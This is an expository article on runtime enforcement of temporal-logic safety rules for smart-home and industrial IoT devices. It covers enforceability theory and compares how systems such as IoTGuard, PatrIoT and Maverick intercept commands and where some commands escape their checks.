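# Runtime enforcement of temporal-logic safety policies on connected devices

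## Connected devices, their commands, and temporal rules about them

Runtime enforcement is a technique from computer security and formal verification. A program called the enforcer intercepts instructions while a system runs, checks each one against a written policy, and can block it, replace it or add instructions of its own. A monitor checks the same sort of policy but only reports violations. When the instructions go to door locks, water valves or conveyor belts, the policy often has to refer to what has happened, in what order, and how long ago. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for writing such conditions exactly.

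A common example in this literature is a home where one app opens a water valve to feed the fire sprinklers and another app closes the valve when it detects a leak. Celik, Tan and McDaniel (2019) described this home in *IOTGUARD*, and Mazhar, Li and colleagues (2023) explained in *MAVERICK* how the two apps can conflict. In their version, the fire app turns on the sprinklers when a sensor detects smoke and the temperature exceeds a threshold. The leak sensor later detects flooding, so the leak app closes the main valve and cuts off water to the sprinklers while the fire is still burning.

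Each app is harmless alone. Without the leak app, the fire app soaks the floor, which is expected when putting out a fire. Without the fire app, the leak app cuts off water that nobody urgently needs. A reviewer who read either program by itself would find nothing to correct, and reading both might not help much, because the programs exchange no messages and are linked by the water on the floor. *PatrIoT* (Yahyazadeh, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) calls this implicit interplay and gives an industrial example in which one app drains hot water from a cooler and the low water level triggers another app that refills it with cold water. In its example of explicit interplay, one app starts a conveyor belt and another app has subscribed to the belt's "rolling" signal. An analyst can find that link by matching outputs to inputs in the code, but finding the link in the sprinkler case also requires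 knowing that sprinklers wet the floor.

### Devices, commands and events

A sensor measures something about its surroundings, such as smoke or temperature. An actuator changes something, for example by turning a bolt, opening a valve or starting a motor. Many products do both, like a smart lock that turns its bolt and reports the bolt's position. Small devices often communicate by low-power radio, using common standards such as Zigbee and Z-Wave, and a hub connects that radio to the ordinary network. The hub connects in turn to an automation platform, the software that collects reports from devices and runs apps. OpenHAB, an open-source platform, can run on a small computer in the house, while Samsung's SmartThings and the service IFTTT rely on remote servers (the cloud). Most apps are short trigger-action rules of the form "when this happens, do that".

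Even one household can have many devices. *Bringing Runtime Verification Home* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) uses data from an experimental two-floor apartment with 219 sensors and actuators, all on OpenHAB. Factories have much the same architecture. Yahyazadeh and colleagues fitted their enforcer to an industrial platform, EVA ICS, as well as to two home platforms. Their running example is a metal melting plant where a robot loads scrap onto a conveyor belt. A faulty app can wreck the belt by ordering the robot to load it when it is already full.

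A command is an instruction to a device to change its state, such as "close valve". An event is a device's report that something has changed, such as "valve closed". An enforcer can stop a command before it reaches the device, but by the time an event arrives, the change has already happened. Commands and events do not match one to one. Celik and colleagues give the example of a door with four possible states (opening, opened, closing, closed) and only two commands, open and close. After the command "close", the door spends some time in the closing state, which no command requests, and the software learns of the final state only from an event.

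Some devices change state without a command. Mazhar and colleagues consider a resident who shuts the main valve by hand for maintenance and forgets to reopen it. The platform receives an event, but it could not have prevented the change because there was no command to intercept. If a fire then starts, the fire app turns on sprinklers that have no water.

### Where commands come from

Commands come from apps on the home's own platform, from people using a phone or voice assistant, and from third-party cloud services. The cloud services are more awkward because the owner can choose the trigger and the resulting command but usually cannot see or change the code in between. Celik and colleagues counted 500 services on IFTTT in May 2018, of which 158 dealt with connected devices. In one version of the sprinkler example from Mazhar and colleagues, the leak app runs on IFTTT, so the owner could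 not add a check for fire to its code.

Trained controllers are programs whose behaviour comes from machine learning instead of hand-written conditions. Yahyazadeh and colleagues included them when they described automation apps as ranging from simple if-then rules to complex learned programs. A learned program may have no readable condition for a reviewer to inspect.

By 2026 language-model agents could also command devices. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page, the owner of a home that runs this open-source platform can let an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude see the state of the home and control its devices. (The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems.) One set of tools restricts the agent to devices that the owner has exposed. Another lets it read all logs and history and perform any action, and by default the agent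 may use every set. Google has built a similar connection to Google Home for outside agents, though Shivam (2026), in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, reported in September that it was still in early access and limited to subscribers in the United States. Shivam also described Amazon's Alexa+, where a person can remark that a room is too hot and the model selects the command to turn on the air conditioner. *HearthNet* (2026) divides the running of a home among several agents with separate roles.

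In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested how well such agents choose commands by comparing the output of six language models with reference answers. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous commands. On 250 requests from the hardest category of an existing benchmark, where each request involves several devices, the best configuration scored 89.9 out of 100. On 25 cases that tested responses to failures, such as power cuts and conflicting sensors, every configuration scored below 49. Stronger models may do better, since they chose their models partly for low cost, and 25 cases make a small test. Still, when they ran agents on a live Home Assistant installation, they excluded all critical devices.

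A rule about the valve applies to a "close" command whichever of these sources produced it. The main advantage of checking commands on their way to the device is that the person who writes the rule does not have to understand the app, the cloud service or the model.

### The parts of an enforcer

Yahyazadeh and colleagues divide an enforcer into three components, with names from the field of access control:

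- The policy enforcement point intercepts the command and holds it.
- The policy decision point takes the command and returns "allow" or "deny".
- The policy information point stores the rules and the relevant information about the system, including device states.

In the burning house, the enforcement point intercepts the leak app's "close valve" command. The decision point looks up the valve rule and the earlier smoke report in the information point and returns "deny", so the enforcement point drops the command. The device states in the store are the enforcer's recorded state, a copy that it updates from events.

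Yahyazadeh and colleagues define a state as an assignment of a value to every variable, for example "closed" to the variable for valve 1. A trace is the sequence of commands, events and states recorded so far. To evaluate a command, their decision point appends the state that the command would produce to the trace and tests whether the longer trace still satisfies the policy.

### Temporal logic about the past

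Ordinary logic can express conditions on a single moment, such as "if the heater is on, the air conditioner is off". Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, adds operators that connect one step of a trace to others. The four versions below connect the current step to earlier ones. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026), a software framework for monitoring, uses the same four. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and i is the current step.

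| Formula | True at step i when |
|---|---|
| previously φ | there is a step before i, and φ held at step i − 1 |
| once φ | φ held at some step up to and including i |
| always φ | φ held at every step from the first to i |
| φ since ψ | ψ held at some step j, no later than i, and φ has held at every step after j up to and including i |

The names of these operators vary between papers. Mazhar and colleagues write "yesterday" for "previously", Yahyazadeh and colleagues write "lastly", and the backward-looking "always" is often called "historically". "Since" is the most powerful of the four. "Once φ" is short for "true since φ", and "always φ" means that "once not φ" is false, so a language with "since" and "previously" can express everything in the table.

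Metric temporal logic adds time bounds. "Once[a, b] φ" holds if φ was true at some moment between a and b time units ago. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) defines the bounded "always[a, b] φ" in the same way, with φ true throughout that window. For "φ since[a, b] ψ", ψ must have held at some moment in the window and φ ever since. Mazhar and colleagues give a rule that needs a bound: every security camera has to be running once the resident has been out for an hour or more. With time in minutes it becomes

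`always ( always[0, 60] away → cameras_on )`

where the arrow means "if … then". Their own policy language cannot express this rule. They left bounds out because bounds would have made two of their tools intractable, one that generates rules from examples and one that analyses finished policies. Yahyazadeh and colleagues included them.

Ulus distinguishes discrete time, where a bound counts steps in the trace, from dense time, where every message carries a timestamp and a bound counts seconds or minutes. Household devices tend to report when something changes, so two consecutive steps may be a second or a whole night apart, which makes a step count a poor substitute for a duration such as an hour.

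### The valve rule, step by step

In words, the rule for the burning house is: do not close the valve if smoke has been detected and no all-clear has followed. Let `smoke` be true at a step where the sensor reports smoke, `all_clear` at a step where an all-clear arrives, and `close` at a step with a command to close the valve. The formula is

`always ( close → not ( (not all_clear) since smoke ) )`

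The inner part, `(not all_clear) since smoke`, is true from a smoke report until the next all-clear. The outer "always" makes the rule an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step. In the policy language of Yahyazadeh and colleagues, a policy author would write a "deny" statement with closing the valve as its target and the inner part as its condition. Their translation into logic gives the same implication.

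The enforcer tests each proposed command as if it were the next step in the trace, and records the command only if the rule still holds.

| Step | What happens | `(not all_clear) since smoke` | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Event: the residents leave | false | holds |
| 2 | Event: smoke | true | holds |
| 3 | Command: sprinklers on | true | holds |
| 4 | Event: water on the floor | true | holds |
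| 5 (proposed) | Command: close valve | true | fails, so the enforcer drops the command |
| 5 | Event: all-clear | false | holds |
| 6 (proposed) | Command: close valve | false | holds, so the enforcer lets the command through |

At the first attempt to close the valve, the evaluator finds smoke at step 2 and no all-clear at steps 3, 4 or 5, so the inner part is true. The command makes `close` true too, so the implication fails. At the second attempt, the smoke report is still in the trace, but the all-clear at the new step 5 makes the inner part false. New smoke at step 7 would make it true again. The evaluator can compute the truth values at each step from those at the previous step, without rereading the trace.

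Other operators would give worse rules. With `previously smoke` as the condition, the enforcer would let the first closing command through, because the entry just before it is the leak report. With `once smoke`, no command could close the valve again after the first smoke report, even if a pipe burst years later. A bounded version, `once[0, 30] smoke`, would allow closing commands again after half an hour, even if the fire was still burning.

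In their own tests, Mazhar and colleagues used a rule that doesn't depend on past events and requires the water valve to be on whenever the fire sprinkler is on. This rule is simpler and needs no all-clear, but an app could still close the valve between steps 2 and 3, after the smoke report and before the sprinklers start. Their rule does cover the case where the resident shut the valve by hand. The formula above refers only to closing commands, so it holds throughout that fire even though the sprinklers stay dry. A policy author who wants both protections has to write both rules.

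Formulas about the past are better suited to enforcement because evaluating them requires no prediction of future states, as *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) notes for monitors. The decision point can therefore return "allow" or "deny" at the moment of the command. A formula about the future may not have a truth value yet, and the monitors that El-Hokayem and Falcone ran on the apartment data return a third verdict, "?", until later events determine it.

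## Which rules can be enforced by intercepting commands

An enforcer can keep the valve rule true by dropping every command that would break it. Some other reasonable rules can't be enforced this way. For example, the owner of the burning house might also want the main valve to reopen some time after the all-clear, but blocking commands won't reopen it if no app ever sends the command to do so. Whether interception is enough depends on the form of the rule and on which changes the enforcer can prevent.

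### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something eventually does. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), define both for a rule P and traces σ and τ:

- P is a safety property if every σ that violates P has a finite beginning σ′ such that every τ starting with σ′ also violates P.
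- P is a liveness property if every finite σ has a continuation τ that satisfies P.

The valve rule is a safety property because once a command closes the valve during the fire, no later step in the trace can repair the violation. "After an all-clear, the valve eventually opens" is a liveness property, because a valve that has been shut for a year may still open tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "The valve opens within ten minutes of an all-clear", makes it a safety property, since nothing can repair the violation if ten minutes pass without the valve opening.

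Both definitions apply to one trace at a time, but some requirements depend on how traces differ from each other. Suppose a family wants the lights not to reveal whether anyone is home. Someone watching from the street can tell only if the lights behave differently when the house is empty, so checking the requirement means comparing traces from the empty house with traces from the occupied one. An enforcer has only the current trace, so it cannot enforce this requirement exactly.

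### What an enforcer can do by halting

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied enforcers that observe a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. He showed that such enforcers can enforce only safety properties. The proof starts from three limits on what they can do:

1. The enforcer observes a single run, so the policy has to be a condition on individual traces.
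2. The enforcer cannot foresee later steps. If the trace so far violates the policy, the program might stop before a later step repairs the violation, so the enforcer has to reject the trace now. It thereby rules out every continuation as well.
3. The enforcer has to act after finitely many steps, so every trace it rejects has a finite beginning that it rejects.

If a trace violates an enforceable policy, some finite beginning of it already violates the policy, by the third limit, and so does every continuation of that beginning, by the second. Every enforceable policy is therefore, by definition, a safety property. The rule about reopening the valve is not. If the valve is still shut a week after the all-clear, halting the automation platform would only make it less likely to open, and the same is true in every later week.

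Schneider also describes the security automaton, a machine for enforcing safety properties. For the valve rule, it needs two states, "fire" and "no fire". A smoke report moves it to "fire" and an all-clear moves it back. In the "fire" state, it has no transition for a command to close the valve, so it rejects that command.

Terminating a whole automation platform over one bad command would be drastic. Schneider considers a milder enforcer, which notifies the program and lets it substitute another step, and finds that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. The limit therefore also applies to an enforcer that allows or denies each command.

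His result implies that halting enforcers placed in series enforce all their rules together, so an author can write many small rules instead of one large one. This need not hold for enforcers that add commands, since one might open a valve that another has just closed. The result also implies that an enforcer for a strict rule enforces any looser rule that follows from the strict one, although it may also stop harmless behaviour, or all behaviour if the strict rule forbids everything.

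### Dropping, adding and delaying actions

Ligatti and colleagues gave the enforcer more powers. Their edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf. It can therefore delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any trace that already obeyed the rule. A halting enforcer cannot meet both requirements when a forbidden trace is the beginning of a permitted one, because it has to stop at the forbidden part and never outputs the permitted whole. An edit automaton can withhold the forbidden part and release it once later actions have made the whole sequence valid. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a class they call infinite renewal properties,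 in which a valid endless trace keeps returning to points where everything so far is valid. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

Delay works well for a stream of data. For example, an electricity meter might send readings in batches, with a rule that every batch must end with a signature. The enforcer holds the readings until the signature arrives and then forwards the batch, so the readings reach the recipient later than they otherwise would. If no signature comes, the enforcer forwards nothing, and the recipient still receives only signed batches.

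Buffering, in which the enforcer holds a command until later commands have shown it to be harmless, is unsuitable for a valve that has to move immediately. While the enforcer holds "open valve", the sprinklers stay dry. The delay can also stall the trace. A fire app might wait for the event "valve open" before it turns on the sprinklers, and that event cannot occur while the enforcer holds the command. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, reject buffering for this sort of system, which has to respond to its surroundings at every step.

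Applying edit automata to a house raises another difficulty. In the model of Ligatti and colleagues, the outside world observes only what the automaton outputs, so an action that the automaton suppresses has not happened. In a house, smoke is already in the room when the enforcer receives the report, and suppressing the report does not remove the smoke.

### Events that the enforcer cannot prevent

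*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this difficulty by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can stop, and only-observable ones, which it can detect but not prevent. In the terms used here, commands are controllable, while events and clock ticks are only observable. Schneider had already noted that a rule against denying someone a resource for more than a set number of seconds is a safety property that no halting enforcer can enforce, because the enforcer cannot stop time.

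Basin and colleagues compare two rules: no login may occur for three time units after a failed attempt, and a delivery must follow every request within three time units. On a smart lock, these might become "no unlocking for three minutes after a wrong code" and "the door locks within three minutes of closing".

An enforcer can enforce the rule about the wrong code by observing the failure, counting ticks, and blocking any "unlock" command that comes too soon. It cannot enforce the deadline for locking by blocking alone. After the door closes and three ticks pass, the trace still satisfies the rule, so a transparent enforcer has to accept it. The fourth tick breaks the rule, but the enforcer cannot prevent a tick. Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but they differ in whether a command or a tick completes the violation.

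Basin and colleagues turn this observation into an exact test. Let U be the set of traces that can occur at all and O the set of only-observable actions. A rule is enforceable by halting, given a U whose finite traces a program can recognise, if and only if three conditions hold:

- Every violating trace in U has a finite beginning that does not end with an action in O and that no continuation in U can repair.
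- A program can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of some permitted trace in U.
- The empty trace satisfies the rule.

To see that the first condition is necessary, suppose an enforcer exists and take the shortest beginning of a violating trace that it rejects. The last action in that beginning must be controllable, because the enforcer has to accept every action in O. For the other direction, build an enforcer that accepts exactly the beginnings of permitted traces. By the first condition, no only-observable action leads out of this set, so the enforcer never has to block an action it can't control.

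Software can apply this test to a rule before anyone installs it. For rules in linear temporal logic, with U given as a finite-state machine, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the rule, though it may take a very long time. Adding time bounds to the rules makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder but still decidable.

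### A heater and a temperature limit

Suppose a parent wants a nursery never to exceed 82°F. The home has a thermometer and an electric heater that accepts the commands "on" and "off". Let `temp` be the thermometer's latest reading and `heater_on` the state of the heater. Three candidate rules look similar, but enforcing them requires different powers.

| Name | Formula | What can complete a violation | What the enforcer needs |
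|---|---|---|---|
| Room rule | `always ( temp ≤ 82 )` | a reading | control over readings, which it lacks |
| Switch-on rule | `always ( turn_on → temp ≤ 78 )` | an "on" command | the power to block |
| Heater rule | `always ( heater_on → temp ≤ 78 )` | an "on" command, or a reading while the heater runs | the power to block and to send "off" |

The room rule fails the test of Basin and colleagues. A trace that ends with a reading of 81 satisfies the rule, but the next reading may be 83, which breaks it, and the enforcer cannot reject a reading. Blocking commands is enough to enforce the switch-on rule, but that rule gives weak protection. An app can turn the heater on at 77, and if no app turns it off, the room keeps getting hotter without any forbidden command. The heater rule prevents this, provided that the enforcer itself sends "off" when a reading above 78 arrives.

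Enforcing the heater rule protects the nursery only through an assumption about heat. As a matter of logic, a trace with the heater off and a reading of 90 satisfies the heater rule and violates the room rule. The heater rule implies the room rule only if

`78 + r × (s + d) + h ≤ 82`

where r is the fastest rate at which the running heater warms the room, s the longest time between readings, d the delay before the heater obeys "off", and h the further rise from heat still stored in the heater, which real heaters do release. The inequality also assumes an accurate thermometer and no other source of heat.

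Suppose a heater warms the room by at most 0.2°F a minute, the thermometer reports every five minutes, the delay is one minute, and the temperature rises a further 2°F. The room then reaches at most 78 + 1.2 + 2 = 81.2°F. If the thermometer reports only every fifteen minutes, the maximum rises to 83.2°F, even though the enforcer never lets a recorded step break the heater rule.

In the theory of Basin and colleagues, such an assumption is a restriction on U, the set of traces that can occur. They use U for the modest assumption that time never stops. The heat inequality is a much stronger assumption, and sunlight through a window can make it false.

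### Adding commands in response to events

The heater rule needs an enforcer that can send commands. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) gives a theory of such enforcers and an implementation, EnfPoly. Metric first-order temporal logic adds variables for data values to metric temporal logic, so one formula, such as "for every door x, if x opens, then …", can cover every door in a building.

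Actions can be suppressable, causable or only observable. For example, suppose an enforcer can keep a door closed or close it, but cannot hold it open. Then "open" is suppressable, "close" is causable but not suppressable, and a knock is only observable. Each step of the trace is a set of simultaneous actions with a timestamp. The enforcer responds to each step with a set of actions to remove and a set to add.

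A rule is enforceable in this setting if, for any trace that satisfies it and any next step, some combination of removals and additions keeps it satisfied. Every enforceable rule is a safety property, but some safety properties, such as "nobody ever knocks", are not enforceable.

In one example, a door must not open within five time units of its last closing and must close within five units of opening. Door 1 opens at time 0, door 2 closes at time 1, and at time 5 the system tries to open door 2. The enforcer removes the opening of door 2, which closed only four units earlier, and adds a closing of door 1, which has been open for five. So an enforcer can meet a deadline if it can perform the required action itself. However, it acts only when a step arrives. If no step arrived for an hour, door 1 would stay open for that hour, so a practical installation needs a clock that supplies regular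 steps.

Hublet and colleagues assume that actions are instantaneous, that whether a rule holds at each step does not depend on the future, and that the enforcer cannot both suppress and cause the same action. A home enforcer could easily break the last assumption, since it may need to block "close valve" at some times and send it at others. Their algorithm could then loop, removing an action to repair one part of a rule and adding it back to repair another. They allow such an action if it is always negated in the formula or never negated.

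They prove that no program can decide for every rule in this class whether it is enforceable, but that every enforceable rule has an equivalent in a guarded form that a program can recognise by its syntax. In guarded form, each description of a violation includes either a suppressable action that is present or a causable action that is absent, so the enforcer always has an action to remove or add. The heater rule has this form. One violation is that an "on" command arrives when the reading is above 78, which the enforcer ends by removing the command. The other is that the heater is running, the reading is above 78, and the current step contains no "off" command, which the enforcer ends by adding one.

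For guarded rules that an existing monitoring algorithm can also evaluate, EnfPoly's enforcement algorithm has been proven to terminate, produce output that satisfies the rule, and leave compliant steps unchanged. Speed should not be an obstacle in a home, since EnfPoly took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event on average on randomly generated rules and traces.

### Change between one reading and the next

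Quantities such as a room's temperature or a car's position change continuously between the steps of a trace. A hybrid automaton describes both these continuous changes and the discrete steps. It has a finite set of modes, such as "heating" and "off", and in each mode differential equations determine how the quantities change. Each mode also has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system remains in it, and transitions between modes have their own conditions. Sarwar and colleagues use such automata to write rules, for example that a thermostat keeps the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees.

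At each tick, the enforcer reads the measurements and the controller's next command, then computes how the measured quantities will change before the next tick. It can forward, suppress or delay the command. If an invariant is about to fail between ticks, the enforcer inserts a command at that moment.

They demonstrate this on a simulated car that must stay more than 10 metres behind another. The car starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, and the car ahead drives at a constant 13.89 metres per second. After one second, the faulty controller orders the car to accelerate. The enforcer delays the order until 1.29 seconds, when the gap passes 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres again, with no command due, and the enforcer inserts "cruise". It suppresses another order to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserts "decelerate" at 10.67 seconds.

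Sarwar and colleagues sketch a proof by induction that the output satisfies the rule, provided that from every non-violating state some action leads to another non-violating state. An automaton could meet this condition even when a violation is already unavoidable. Suppose it requires only a gap above 10 metres, and a fast car is 10.5 metres behind a slow one. The condition is met because "brake" leads to a mode in which the gap is still 10.5 metres at that instant, even though no amount of braking could keep the gap above 10 metres. Their demonstration accounts for this by setting the invariants from a curve of safe speeds, which they computed in advance from the car's braking limit.

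The method also needs an exact model of the motion and a type of automaton whose reachable states a program can compute. The enforcer responded in 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, but the only evidence is one simulated case. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors and physical hardware to future work.

### The guarantee as an argument with five premises

These theories support the same kind of guarantee. At each step the enforcer has some choices: it can pass a command on, drop it, replace it, add commands or do nothing. Call a choice permitted if the rules hold in every next state that the enforcer's model lists for that choice in the current state. For rules about the past, the state includes whatever the enforcer has to remember, such as an alarm with no all-clear since. The claim that an enforcer prevents harm then rests on five premises:

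1. Every command passes the enforcer. A heater with a manual switch breaks this premise.
2. The enforcer's recorded state is correct. A thermometer stuck at 70°F breaks it.
3. The enforcer's model covers every possible next state. A heater that goes on warming the room after "off" breaks it if the model leaves out stored heat.
4. A permitted choice always exists. If the room is at its limit, the sun is shining in and the heater is already off, there may be none.
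5. The rules fail whenever the harm of concern is about to occur. A limit of 82°F breaks this premise if a particular baby is in danger at 80.

If the first four premises hold, the rules are never violated. The proof is by induction on the steps of the trace. The rules hold at the start because the guarantee assumes a safe start. Suppose they have held up to step n. By premise 1, no command can take effect at the next step unless the enforcer allows it. By premise 2, the enforcer applies its model to the true current state. By premise 4, at least one choice is permitted, and the enforcer makes a permitted one. By premise 3, the state that follows is one of those the model lists for that choice, and the rules hold in all of them. So the rules hold at step n + 1.

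All of this assumes that the enforcer's code works and that nobody can tamper with it. Schneider states that assumption separately. He also requires the enforcer's input to be correct and complete, which corresponds to premises 1 and 2.

Making premise 3 easier to believe can make premise 4 harder to satisfy. If an engineer adds sunlight to the model, for example, each choice has more possible next states. The rules have to hold in all of them, so fewer choices are permitted. If the model allows for enough sun, there may be no permitted choice on a hot afternoon unless the enforcer can also turn on an air conditioner. Finding out whether a permitted choice will always exist requires a computation over many future steps, which shields are designed to do.

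The induction never uses premise 5. Suppose a rule requires the main valve to be open whenever the sprinklers are on, but the water company has shut off the supply in the street. The valve is open, the recorded state is correct, and the enforcer has made only permitted choices, but no water reaches the sprinklers. Schneider describes the same gap in software: a rule against sending messages gives no protection unless its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one, including obscure ones. Only someone who knows the house, the program or the factory can judge whether a rule covers every way the harm could occur.

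## How IoT policy enforcers check a single command

Most enforcers for connected homes use a one-step check on each command. The enforcer predicts the devices' state right after the command and tests whether that state satisfies the policy. The test needs little memory or time. It is harder to make sure that every command goes through the test, as the first premise of the guarantee requires.

### From interception to verdict

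Suppose an app sends a command to turn on the gas stove while the residents are out. Mazhar and colleagues tested their enforcer, Maverick, on this case with the rule that the stove is off whenever the residents are away, on vacation or asleep. The check runs as follows:

1. The enforcer intercepts the command and holds it.
2. It copies its recorded state, here "residents away, stove off", and changes the copy as the command would, to "residents away, stove on".
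3. It evaluates the rules on the copy, using stored values for any part of a rule that refers to the past.
4. If all the rules hold, it forwards the command. Here the stove rule fails, so it drops the command.

After forwarding a command, Maverick updates its recorded state only when the device reports the change, so a lost command doesn't create a false entry.

The expected state is a copy of the recorded state, changed only for the device the command addresses. After "sprinklers on", it shows the sprinklers running and the floor still dry, because the check doesn't model water. The enforcer registers the wet floor when the leak sensor reports it.

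The enforcer evaluates the state that would follow the command. If it evaluated the state before the command, the stove would still be off, so the rule would hold and the command would go through. Evaluating the earlier state works only if the rule names the command, as in "deny turning on the stove if the residents are away". Rules in PatrIoT have this form, which may explain why two descriptions of that system disagree. Yahyazadeh and colleagues, who built it, say it checks the state after the command, whereas *VETIOT* (Nafis, Chowdhury and Hoque, 2023) says it checks the current state. If a rule names a command and otherwise refers only to other devices, both checks give the same verdict.

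### What the enforcer has to remember

A rule with "since" can depend on something that happened months ago, but the enforcer doesn't need to keep months of records. Let S(i) be the truth value of "A since B" at step i. Then

`S(i) = B(i) or ( A(i) and S(i − 1) )`

with S false before the first step. This follows from the definition of "since". If the step at which B held is the current one, B holds now. If it is an earlier one, A has to hold now, and the rest of the condition is "A since B" at the previous step. Everything relevant about the earlier trace is therefore in the single value S(i − 1).

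Yahyazadeh and colleagues have a rule for a production line that shows the recurrence at work. To keep a second pallet off an occupied conveyor belt, it denies starting the loading robot if no batch has been processed since the last start. In the notation used here, it reads

`always ( start → not previously ( (not processed) since start ) )`

Without the operator "previously", a proposed start would count as the last start, and the rule would deny every start, including the first. In the table, S is the value of `(not processed) since start`.

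| Step | What happens | S before | Verdict | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proposed) | Command: start robot | false | allow | true |
| 2 (proposed) | Command: start robot | true | deny | true |
| 2 | Event: batch processed | true | none needed | false |
| 3 (proposed) | Command: start robot | false | allow | true |

When the enforcer denies a command, it must also discard the values it computed for the trial step. If another rule blocked the first start and the enforcer stored S as true anyway, it would then deny every start until a batch had been processed. No batch could be processed, because the robot had never loaded one.

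Maverick evaluates rules with this recurrence. Mazhar and colleagues store two bits for each sub-formula, one for its current value and one for its value at the previous step. A rule with ten sub-formulas needs 20 bits however long the system has been running, and the time to check a rule grows in proportion to its length.

To enforce a policy with a time bound, an enforcer must store more than one bit. In one of PatrIoT's rules for homes, an app may close the water valve only if the fire sprinkler has not been on in the last five hours. The enforcer can store the last time the sprinkler was on and compare it with the current time. PatrIoT's policies can also depend on counts of events. For a room with a card reader on the outside, a rule from Yahyazadeh and colleagues allows the door to unlatch from the inside only if the number of granted entries exceeds the number of times it has unlatched.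 The enforcer needs only two integers to check this rule, which would stop a burglar who climbed in through a window from walking out through the door into the rest of the building.

### Where the check sits

Three of the systems put the check inside the apps. A program called an instrumentor rewrites an app's source code before the owner installs it. In PatrIoT, the instrumentor wraps every call that would send a command to a device in an "if" statement, so that the call runs only if the decision function returns "allow". All the apps call the same decision function, and a lock makes them take turns so that no state changes during a check. *Expat* (2019), by Yahyazadeh, Podder and colleagues, had already used this kind of guard for OpenHAB, with rules about present states only. PatrIoT, its successor, added the operators for the past and versions for two more platforms.

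IoTGuard, by Celik and colleagues, also rewrites apps, but its decision function runs on a separate server. Just before an app acts, the inserted code sends the server the event that triggered the app, the commands the app is about to issue and the conditions that led to them. The app then waits for the server to reply "pass" or "reject".

The server stores these reports as a graph, with an arrow from each event to each command that followed from it. If one app's command is another app's trigger, their arrows join up. In one of the tests, a rule on IFTTT turned off the lights at 11 pm, a second app responded to the dark by switching the home to sleeping mode, and a third responded to sleeping mode by turning off appliances, among them the alarm. The graph then contains the path

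`11 pm → lights off → sleeping mode → alarm off`

and IoTGuard blocks the last step, because one of its rules requires the security system to stay on. This test is called reachability analysis: the server looks for a path from one event or state to another that a rule forbids. Celik and colleagues didn't have to list every possible state of the home in advance, since the graph grows as apps run.

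This check can miss a violation that does not lie on a path in the graph. In an example from Nafis and colleagues, a rule allows the living-room window to be open only if the heater and air conditioner are off. One app opens the window when the television comes on. Later the room reaches 90°F, and another app turns on the air conditioner. Neither app triggered the other, so the graph has no path from the open window to the air conditioner, and the server allows the command. A one-step check on the state after the command would deny the command because the window would be open with the air conditioner on.

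The graph can also lack an event altogether. In another of their tests, smoke triggered no app, so no inserted code ran and the server never received the report. When the leak sensor later triggered an app that closes the water valve, the server allowed the command, although a rule forbade that app to close the valve while the smoke detector was on. (Nafis and colleagues had to write their own version of IoTGuard, because its published code is incomplete, so some of these failures might come from their version. The two described here follow from the design that Celik and colleagues published.)

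Maverick enforces rules on the network and doesn't modify the apps. Mazhar and colleagues modified a message broker, a program that relays messages between machines, and ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The broker connects the devices to the automation services. It evaluates the rules when a service sends a command, when a device reports a change, and at regular intervals. Checking device reports lets Maverick send corrective actions, such as locking a door that someone left unlocked.

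### Commands that never reach the check

Whether the first premise holds depends mostly on where the check sits.

| Source or destination of the command | IoTGuard, Expat and PatrIoT | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| From an instrumented app on the home's own platform | checked | checked if the device connects through the broker |
| From an app on a third-party cloud service | missed | checked if the service and the device connect through the broker |
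| From a person's phone | missed | checked if it travels through the broker |
| To a device with an encrypted link to its own cloud | checked if an instrumented app sends it | missed |

An instrumentor needs source code, so it cannot guard apps that run on IFTTT. Yahyazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that PatrIoT cannot regulate commands from IFTTT or from a platform's own phone app. They suggest moving the check into the platform's backend, the central software that handles all commands. The owner of an OpenHAB installation could do that, but for SmartThings, Samsung would have to cooperate.

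Celik and colleagues included IFTTT rules in their tests. They wrote a SmartThings app from the text of each rule, giving it the same trigger and action, and ran it in Samsung's simulator. The experiment therefore shows that IoTGuard can check such a rule once it has the code. In a real home, the rule would run on IFTTT's servers, and its commands would reach the device unchecked.

Maverick can intercept commands from IFTTT. Mazhar and colleagues confirmed this on a small physical set-up with a smart lock, an outlet and a bulb, with IFTTT connected through SmartThings. They connected none of the three devices directly to the SmartThings hub, because commands sent over a direct connection would have bypassed the broker. Coverage therefore depends on the installation. If someone later pairs a new lock with the hub in the usual way, commands from the hub to that lock will bypass the broker.

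The larger gap in Maverick is that, as Mazhar and colleagues state, it does not support devices that communicate with their service over TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. A Wi-Fi camera, for example, might accept commands only from its maker's cloud over TLS. Maverick sits between the device and the service, and TLS is designed to stop a machine in that position from reading or altering messages.

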